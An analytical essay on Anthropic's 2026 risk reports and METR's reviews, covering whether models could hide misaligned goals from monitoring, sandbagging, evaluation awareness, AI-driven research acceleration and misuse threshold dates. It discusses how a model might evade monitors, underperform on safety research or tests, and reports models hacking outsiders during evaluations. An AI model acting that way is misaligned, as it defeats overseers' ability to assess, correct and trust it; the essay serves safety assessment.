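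The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that most press coverage led with this change. The change is smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic wrote that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The categories also differ somewhat, since the first two reports rate "sabotage risk" and the August report rates misalignment in high-stakes settings. Even so, the ratings have moved in one direction, and Anthropic said in April, before it changed the label, that the risk had increased.

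METR's finding that Anthropic's best internal models could barely recognise a good plan for evading monitoring supports Claim 1, but it predates the launch of Mythos 5. Mythos 5 took most of the actions against outsiders in AISI's cybersecurity exercise. Those actions show that the model would break rules, but they are weak evidence about how well it could hide.

### How the other claims are meant to carry the conclusion

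Anthropic's conclusion also depends on Claims 2 to 6, which divide misalignment into three kinds. The first is known misalignment, which is behaviour that Anthropic has already seen, such as a model cheating to finish a task. The other two are kinds of severe misalignment that Anthropic has not found: pervasive misalignment, which would appear in a wide range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in particular ones. For each kind, the risk is roughly the chance that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and the chance that safeguards fail to stop it.

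| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm it would do | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | high, since Anthropic has seen it | low (Claim 2) | low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | very low (Claim 3) | no separate claim | somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | low expected harm overall (Claim 4) | included in Claim 4 | low (Claim 5) |

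The argument about known misalignment depends least on the model being incapable. Anthropic has seen the behaviour and judges that it would do little harm, which could be true even of a model that was good at hiding. But Anthropic has to interpret incidents correctly to make that judgement. Mowshowitz repeats a complaint by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, about a letter the company sent to Congress. The letter described cases of Claude hacking outsiders as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of the tests, and Anthropic later walked this back. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

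Pervasive hidden misalignment is the most dangerous kind, and Claim 3 is where Anthropic addresses it. It gives four reasons for thinking that this kind is very unlikely:

- its experience with earlier models, which makes hidden misalignment "unlikely"
- its experience with training processes deliberately designed to be adversarial, which makes it "somewhat unlikely"
- the particular training that the covered models received, which also makes it "somewhat unlikely"
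- the alignment assessment of the models, which makes it "unlikely"

These reasons support Anthropic's "very unlikely" only in combination, and only if they are at least partly independent. A model with strong covert capabilities would directly weaken the last reason, because it could hide its goals from the assessment. It would also weaken Claim 6, because it would be better at getting past safeguards.

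An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this could matter. A developer starts with a 5% chance that its model has undetected severe, pervasive misalignment. Its assessment would miss the problem 20% of the time, and its safeguards would then fail 40% of the time. After a clean assessment, the chance that the model is misaligned falls to about 1%, and the chance of harm is about 0.4%. If the model instead has strong covert capabilities, so that the assessment reveals nothing and the safeguards fail 80% of the time, the chance of misalignment stays at 5% and the chance of harm is 4%, about ten times as high.

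If the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has these capabilities, that possibility adds 0.4 percentage points to the total risk, as much as the 90% chance that the model lacks them. Strong covert capabilities can therefore account for about half the risk even if the developer is right that they are unlikely.

The connection can also work in Anthropic's favour. A researcher at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI models safely even if they are misaligned, argues that a model may need strong covert capabilities for coherent misaligned goals to survive training, because training would tend to remove goals that showed in the model's behaviour. If so, evidence for Claim 1 is also evidence for Claim 3, since a model that cannot hide its goals probably has no very dangerous ones. The researcher therefore wants developers to justify their starting estimates of covert ability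 more carefully. The same argument makes the loss of Claim 1 more serious, because Anthropic would lose part of its case that misalignment is rare as well as its case that it could find it.

Claim 5 is less exposed to this problem, but it doesn't cover every harm equally. Anthropic separately considers diffuse sandbagging, in which a model performs slightly worse on many tasks, such as those in safety research. Because such a model never has to hide a single conspicuous act, it may need less covert ability than a model that steals its own weights. Tests like SHADE-Arena, which look for distinct side tasks, would provide little evidence about diffuse sandbagging.

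The last two claims address common gaps in inability arguments. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has thought of the important routes to harm, the assumption that Balesni and colleagues put first. Claim 8 is that there is little risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, which a model's inability to scheme would not rule out.

The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review could catch errors of logic, but it is poor evidence for Claim 1, because a model that could deceive Anthropic's testers could presumably also write a favourable review.

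### What Anthropic thinks could be wrong

Anthropic lists four limitations of its assessment: models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than it believes, and some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. The first three bear on Claim 1.

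Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers its methods for measuring evaluation awareness imperfect. According to Kumari, Anthropic says a model that recognises a test might underperform on it to improve its chances of deployment or face less monitoring, or because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly.

The second motive is a particular problem for tests of covert ability, because these tests ask the model to be deceptive. Evaluators could mistake an honest model's half-hearted attempt at a SHADE-Arena side task for inability. This error would matter if Anthropic later trained the model to follow such instructions more readily, or if someone stole the weights and removed the model's reluctance.

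Evaluators can reduce this problem by testing a version of the model that refuses less. Anthropic's February Risk Report included an alignment assessment of such a version of Opus 4.6. A similar version could show how much of a low score on covert capabilities comes from unwillingness. It would be less useful against a model that strategically underperformed, since the model could do so without refusing.

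### How long the claim can last

A sudden change with scale would make Claim 1 very hard to forecast. The published SHADE-Arena scores rose by only a few percentage points between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, but this is weak evidence that the next several generations of models will remain poor at hiding, because scores near zero are a bad basis for a trend. If a covert task requires a model to get several steps right, the overall success rate can stay close to zero while every step improves. With five independent steps, a model that succeeds 50% of the time on each completes the task 3% of the time. At 80% per step it completes the task 33% of the time, and at 90%, 59% of the time.

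By August, Anthropic had also lost one way to check its expectations. According to Axios, it was less confident about Model 2 than it had been in previous reports because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". These tests measure general ability, not concealment. But Anthropic had used Opus 4.6's limited reliability in complex tasks to argue that the model could not undermine its assessment, and saturated tests make that limit much harder to demonstrate for a stronger model.

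Anthropic gives each report a coverage date, which makes the assurance easy to interpret. The February report covered the period up to 24 February and the August report up to 15 July, nearly five months later. If time horizons double every four months, they would more than double in that interval. Anthropic published the August report a month after its coverage date, and Claude Opus 5.5 followed in September.

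The claim also has to hold while Anthropic uses a model internally, which can begin months before release. Amodei wrote, in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking. METR's projection for OpenAI allowed only 60 days between a model's internal use and its release, half as long. A forecaster who starts from Anthropic's public releases should therefore expect the claim to stop holding for internal use several months earlier than the release dates suggest.

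### METR's review of October 2026

METR's review of the August argument appeared on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, "relatively lightweight" and say they based it solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. According to Mowshowitz, METR questions the report's methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

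This agreement gives Claim 1 only limited support. Even if the models were good at hiding their actions, the overall risk could be low because they are not inclined to cause harm or because safeguards would stop them. The reviewers also could not test the evidence independently. They could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from what it had written, but not whether, for example, a model had performed as well as it could on a stealth test.

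Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it made no redactions, and its comments did not change any of their conclusions. METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, although companies give it free access to models.

The review was lighter than the two before it, even though Anthropic was now less reassuring about the risk. For Opus 4.6, METR had been able to question Anthropic and use its own measurements. Jurkovic and colleagues explain that Anthropic engaged them before announcing new terms for independent evaluators, and that they expect better access in future. Anthropic did give METR extensive non-public data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR again judged catastrophic risk to be low, but thought it plausible that the models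 had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, considers the August report moderately good news because Anthropic disclosed problems it did not have to disclose, provided it did not silently leave out the worst ones. Claim 1 needs a similar condition, because the most detailed evidence about the covert abilities of Mythos 5 and Model 2 comes from Anthropic itself, and no outside evaluator has published its own tests of those abilities in Model 2.

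## Anthropic's argument that its models could not greatly accelerate AI research

In another inability claim, Anthropic argues in its risk reports that its models have not sped up AI development enough to cross a threshold it set in advance. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk as very low, based largely on a survey of its own staff. In August it wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

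### Why research ability matters for misalignment

Speeding up research is not harmful in itself, but a model that does AI research helps to build its successors. It may write their training code, prepare their data and design their safety tests. If it were misaligned, it could pass on its aims or weaken the tests, and it would have many opportunities to do so. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) quotes Anthropic as reporting that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic put the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings.

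Faster research also makes every other inability argument fail sooner. The invented company's model was sixteen months away from the dangerous level. If progress were 1.9 times as fast from now on, the model would get there in about eight and a half months, and the company would have about half as long to prepare the monitoring that has to replace its inability argument, unless AI sped up that work too. Forecasters have to avoid counting the same acceleration twice. A doubling time measured on 2026 models already includes any acceleration up to then, so only further acceleration should move the date again.

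A misaligned model's chances to interfere with its successors depend on how much of the work it does and how carefully people check it. Anthropic's threshold is instead about the speed of the company's progress, which affects how soon other dangers arrive. A model could write most of a company's code without speeding up progress much if researchers still had to wait weeks for each training run. The company could then stay below the threshold and still give its model thousands of chances to leave a flaw in the next one. Anthropic relies on its claims about covert capabilities and monitoring to address that danger.

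### From rule-out tests to a staff survey

In 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for dangerous capabilities, had two thresholds for AI research. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It would cross the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress, which Anthropic defined as compressing two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, into one year.

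Anthropic used rule-out tests to argue that its models were below the lower threshold. Each test was a research engineering task, and a model that scored badly on it could hardly do a researcher's whole job. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic also had internal evidence, which it shared with METR during the pilot review.

The tests soon became too easy. In one recurring test, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Opus 4 roughly tripled the original speed in May 2025, while Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed in April 2026. The test still measures improvement between models, but Anthropic can no longer use it to rule out that a model could greatly accelerate AI research.

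In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had saturated most of the company's automated research tests. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead, none of whom thought that better tools and supporting software could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

A unanimous answer from 16 people is weaker evidence than it looks. If one in six of the staff Anthropic could have asked had disagreed, a random sample of 16 would still have had about a 5% chance of including none of them. The question also covered only three months, so the answers applied only until May.

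That month, METR published its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had argued in its February Risk Report that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. METR's own research had also shown that people are bad at this kind of estimate. The developers in its early 2025 study thought that AI had cut their working time by about 20%, but it had added 19%. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

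Its most serious objection was that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. A survey about replacing researchers cannot detect this, because a company could truthfully say that it had not replaced anyone even if AI had doubled every researcher's output.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Its own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of those fields. These are good reasons to believe that Opus 4.6 was safe in this respect, but Anthropic could not have used them when it released the model. Three months could be a long time to wait for outside evidence about a stronger model. METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answer options,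 and other evidence that would give earlier warning.

### A threshold based on speed

By August, Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research. The LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes the key phrase in the new definition, "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes this as making two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI model helps build a better one.) She reports that Anthropic plans, by the time it reaches this point, to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. If it crossed the threshold, Anthropic would therefore switch from an inability argument to a control argument.

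The new definition addresses METR's objection, since progress can double without any researcher losing a job. But the threshold now measures a company's rate of progress instead of a model's abilities. An evaluator can test a model on a research task before release, whereas that rate only becomes clear after several new models, when the models that caused an acceleration have already been in use for months.

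The definition also compares present progress with a past rate, whereas Anthropic said in August, according to Benzinga, that research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. If a company hires many good researchers while it adopts AI, its progress may double compared with the past even though AI caused only part of the gain.

Anthropic now relied more on internal measures of productivity and progress. In June, it reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. It added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

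Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that the eightfold increase nevertheless implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of an Anthropic researcher. One simple economic model shows how this can follow. Suppose a researcher's output is

output = code^s × other work^(1 − s)

where s is the share of working time spent on coding. If code increases eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^s. For a researcher who spends a third of the time coding, that is exactly 2. If only half the extra code is useful, so that the real increase is fourfold, output rises by a factor of about 1.6.

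Kwa assumed that newer code was as good and as concise, line for line, as code written before 2025. He presented the conclusion as his own opinion and noted that others at METR disagreed. His estimate is also for individual researchers. A researcher who does twice as much work may still have to wait for computing power to test it, so the company's progress could speed up by much less.

Anthropic was less certain in private than in public. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the version of the August report that METR read gave a central estimate of the speed-up just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It thought "roughly two" would have been more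 informative than "less than two".

A developer that thinks it has plausibly crossed a threshold can no longer rule that out. By that standard, Anthropic's argument no longer held by the time it published the August report, although the public version made the argument seem firmer.

### How METR measured the acceleration

METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It did not ask to test the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

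METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research group, designed the original index to combine many benchmarks into one score, even when different models have taken different tests. It assumes that a model's score p on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

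p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's general capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. Fitting the curve to all the results at once gives each model a value of θ, which is the basis of its index score. A model that does well on hard benchmarks therefore gets a high score even if nobody tested it on the easy ones.

Anthropic has not clearly explained how its version of the index differs from Epoch's. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence at the top of Epoch's. If he is right, Anthropic's index more closely measures the skills that would speed up AI research, but it also gives more weight to the work at which Anthropic's models have improved most.

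METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It dated models by when they became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could include models that Anthropic never released.

That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include or the assumption about how difficulty is distributed across a benchmark's tasks. That assumption determines the shape of the curve, and a different shape stretches or compresses the top of the scale, where the newest models are. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative assumptions, and METR found that most of them fitted the data about equally well.

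| Analysis | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate, with those models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes the difference between the first two estimates to its data on newer, unreleased models. Including those models raises the average. Mowshowitz points out that it also rules out the argument, possible with public models alone, that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

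METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure it got when it included all developers' models. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier scores were too low, Anthropic's acceleration is smaller than 1.9 suggests.

METR's estimate could be too high for other reasons. The benchmarks consist of tasks that a program or a language model can grade, so they may miss slower progress in work that is harder to define. Naam makes a similar objection about time horizons. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before October 2025.

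### What Anthropic redacted

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's conclusions depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended the decision in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but thought that revealing what was driving the acceleration would give others "a roadmap". This danger is real, since publishing methods for faster research would bring end dates forward at other companies too. But the redacted evidence is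 also commercially valuable, and outsiders cannot tell how much of it Anthropic withheld for safety reasons.

Without that evidence, the public case for a doubling is mostly the benchmark estimate, which ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis. METR's more confident judgement relies on material that readers cannot see, and METR acknowledged that they therefore had to trust its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Even the METR and Anthropic researchers who had seen the material were uncertain how to interpret much of it, and METR's team was not unanimous.

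The result surprised METR, which is one reason to take its judgement seriously. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack with METR, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. It was much more confident that a faster increase in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez said that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

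These causes are hard to separate because they all changed at the same time. In its early 2025 study, METR could randomly assign which tasks developers did with AI, but nobody can run a frontier AI company through the same year both with and without AI. A better model is also both a result of faster research and a tool for speeding it up further, so the order of events does not clearly show which caused which.

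Anthropic's staff also disagreed on the answer. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they tried far more with AI. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Each could be right about their own part of the company.

Anthropic staff's estimates of their own productivity gains are much higher than METR's estimate of the company's acceleration. In informal Slack polls, they reported that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average in October, double the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these polls little weight because people answered quickly and individual productivity is not the same as company-wide progress.

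Redwood Research had already doubted a smaller number. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold gain, taken literally, would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI entirely if each technical employee could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, writing and thinking. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

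A simple calculation allows a comparison of the polls with METR's estimate. Suppose progress grows with the square root of research labour, because researchers also need computing power and eventually run short of good ideas. A true twelvefold gain in labour would then make progress about 3.5 times as fast. If AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast, the gain in labour would be only about threefold. The square root is only illustrative, but the staff's estimates are much too high unless extra labour adds very little to progress.

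### Whether the July models had crossed the threshold

In a review published on the same day as its study, METR rated the catastrophic risk from the July models as low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because the threshold is meant to be reached before the danger arises, so that safeguards are ready in time. A low risk rating therefore does not show that Anthropic was below the threshold.

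Whether the models had crossed the threshold depends partly on how one reads its definition. One reading counts only AI's contribution. If total acceleration is 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is below a doubling. Total acceleration would have to be 2.25 for AI alone to double the rate, which is well within METR's range. But if the definition compares total progress with the rate before AI assistance, the company's other gains count too. METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025, also already included some AI help. If AI had been speeding up research by 10% in that period, the acceleration over the rate without AI would be 2.1, not 1.9.

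Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the study and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had concluded otherwise only weeks earlier in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, where it reported no sustained doubling. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in the card.

The threshold requires a sustained doubling of the rate of progress. A short burst of progress, for example from training one unusually large model, can double the rate for a few months without any change in how fast the company does research, so it was reasonable for Anthropic to wait for more data before declaring that the threshold had been crossed. Waiting is riskier if the threshold is supposed to give early warning, because it takes months to collect enough data to confirm a sustained doubling. The estimate of at least 1.5 is consistent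 with METR's figure of about two.

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against its policy. Evidence that the company was just below two would not restore the inability argument for long, because the estimate has risen as newer models were added to nearly the same data, from 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card to METR's 1.9.

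### Whether the acceleration would sustain itself

A company that progresses twice as fast reaches each end date sooner. If its progress also keeps speeding up, a forecast based on the present rate will be too late by a growing margin. METR's notes include a July 2026 piece by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a paper that models whether the feedback from AI to AI research could become strong enough to sustain itself.

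Such models combine two effects. When AI models become twice as capable, they help researchers more, which speeds up research by some factor x. The next doubling also takes y times as much research, because researchers have already used the easiest ideas. Each doubling therefore takes y/x times as long as the one before.

If y is larger than x, each doubling takes longer than the last, and AI assistance only slows the decline. If x is larger, each doubling takes less time than the last. With a first doubling of four months and y/x equal to 0.8, the second takes 3.2 months, the third takes about 2.6, and all the doublings together would fit within twenty months. Nothing real can double without limit in a fixed time, so something outside the calculation, such as a shortage of chips, would have to stop the process. The outcome depends heavily on y/x, which nobody can measure precisely, and at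 1.1 instead of 0.8 the process slows down steadily.

In its study, METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it was not confident that it had found them all. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so others cannot check it.

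The estimate of 1.9 does not settle the matter either, because it is an average over the year since October 2025. A company that sped up once and then stayed at the higher rate could have the same average as one that was still accelerating. METR's interviews suggested that AI was still mainly helping people rather than contributing on its own, with some signs that this would change soon. Those signs are a reason to expect more acceleration from the next models, since a larger autonomous contribution would increase x, but they are not a finding about the present models.

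### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI, by contrast, announced on 6 September 2026 in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the research priorities. The Indian Express quotes the company as saying it is "making strong progress" toward a more capable AI researcher by March 2028.

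The definition of the intern resembles Anthropic's old threshold of an entry-level researcher, but it is less demanding because the intern needs people to direct its work. OpenAI reported in September that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully. Agents that need this much help cannot yet be left to work alone for a week, as an employee can.

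OpenAI's claim is about which tasks its agents can do, while Anthropic's threshold is about how fast the company progresses, so the announcements don't show which company is ahead. The highest self-improvement threshold in the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, required developing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. A company that doubled its rate of progress would reach Anthropic's threshold but remain far below OpenAI's.

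Announcing the intern also gives OpenAI reason to overstate its agents' research ability to investors and recruits, whereas a company that argues its models cannot accelerate research has the opposite incentive. METR's study is the only detailed outside check on such claims so far, and it covered only Anthropic.

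## Why the dates for misuse thresholds may not carry over

Anthropic's threshold for research speed is new, and a METR researcher and the company have reached different conclusions about whether its models have crossed it. The thresholds for misuse, meaning harm that a person deliberately causes with a model's help, are older and have public dates. Anthropic stopped ruling out dangerous help with weapons in May 2025, and OpenAI followed in July. Those dates may not predict when inability arguments about misalignment will end, because they mark when developers became cautious, possibly well before their models became dangerous. A misaligned model also needs different abilities from one that helps a malicious person.

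### The 2025 decisions on biological and chemical weapons

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. Separate models called classifiers checked requests and answers to block help with biological weapons, and tighter security made it harder for criminals and other non-state attackers to steal the weights. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required these safeguards for models at the CBRN-3 threshold (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defines this threshold as the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific or technical education in acquiring, making or using such weapons.

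Anthropic called its safeguards for Opus 4 a precautionary measure, writing that "we could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard." It did not claim that the model had this ability. Under its policy, the stricter rules also apply to a model that it has not yet shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic added that it might remove the safeguards if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was confused about how Anthropic distinguished a model that had reached the threshold from one that it treated as if it had. Forecasters can't use the date of a precautionary decision to tell when the dangerous ability arrived.

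Test results were only part of the reason for the timing. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. But after launching Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had already decided to put stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model, whether or not it had established that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready early and to start improving the safeguards through use. The May 2025 date therefore partly reflects the timing of a product launch. Protection was also incomplete after that date, since The Next Web reports that the classifiers did not run on 133 million contractor chats between then and April 2026.

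OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a model that can browse the web and run programs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for each kind of risk, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the model's assistance is compared with the tools available in 2021. This is a threshold for uplift, the improvement in a person's performance from using the model.

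In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI employee as saying that it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without the safeguards, even though nobody could be sure they were needed. OpenAI used nearly the same wording for GPT-5 in August.

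OpenAI's own results were mixed. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, ChatGPT agent scored no higher than earlier models, and even GPT-4o was above the average human score of 40%. On open-ended questions about laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any earlier model but lower than the median scientist with a PhD. Seven experts each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could help graduate students a great deal, but it still gave wrong details that could waste months of a semi-experienced person's work and thousands of dollars.

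OpenAI's main reason was that its earlier models were already "on the cusp" of High, and it believed that recent gains, though each looked minor, could together take a model over the threshold. If so, no single model marks the crossing, and OpenAI could have defended making the same decision one model earlier or later.

### A laboratory trial of uplift

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured uplift directly. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The tasks used a harmless virus to model viral reverse genetics, the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.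 The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models included Claude Opus 4 and ran without safety classifiers.

The core sequence was to grow human cells, assemble DNA and produce the virus. Four of the 77 people with models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). But the models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

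This result doesn't show that the 2025 decisions were unnecessary. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which participants did not. But the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst case, because newer models, better tools and more practised users could increase the effect.

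The trial shows that a long time can pass between when tests stop ruling out an ability and when anyone can demonstrate it. Anthropic could not rule out significant help in May 2025. In February 2026, the largest public trial on the question, using models of the same generation, still found no clear effect on the most important outcome. Experts and skilled forecasters in a companion survey had expected 27% of the people with models to finish, and 12% of the others. A misalignment forecast that starts from May 2025 as the date when models became able to help novices make weapons may well be starting too early.

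### OpenAI's cyber ratings in 2026

OpenAI's ratings of its models' hacking ability produced the only decision of the five in this table that rested on a positive finding.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Developer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | CBRN-3 | could not rule it out |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | no definitive evidence |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cyber | could not rule it out |
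| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Critical, cyber | could not rule it out |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical, cyber | believed the model met it |

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. In July 2025, ChatGPT agent was below this level. Neither it nor earlier models could break into a simulated online shop until OpenAI gave them part of the solution. In November, OpenAI also rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High, but expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". They did so within about three months, at least if a precautionary rating counts.

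OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not "rule out the possibility that it may be capable enough". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less careful on the day of release, 5 February 2026, when he called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). Anyone who collected threshold dates from such statements would wrongly record that OpenAI had confirmed the ability.

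The Critical level requires much more. A model must either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was still in development. On 1 September, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold".

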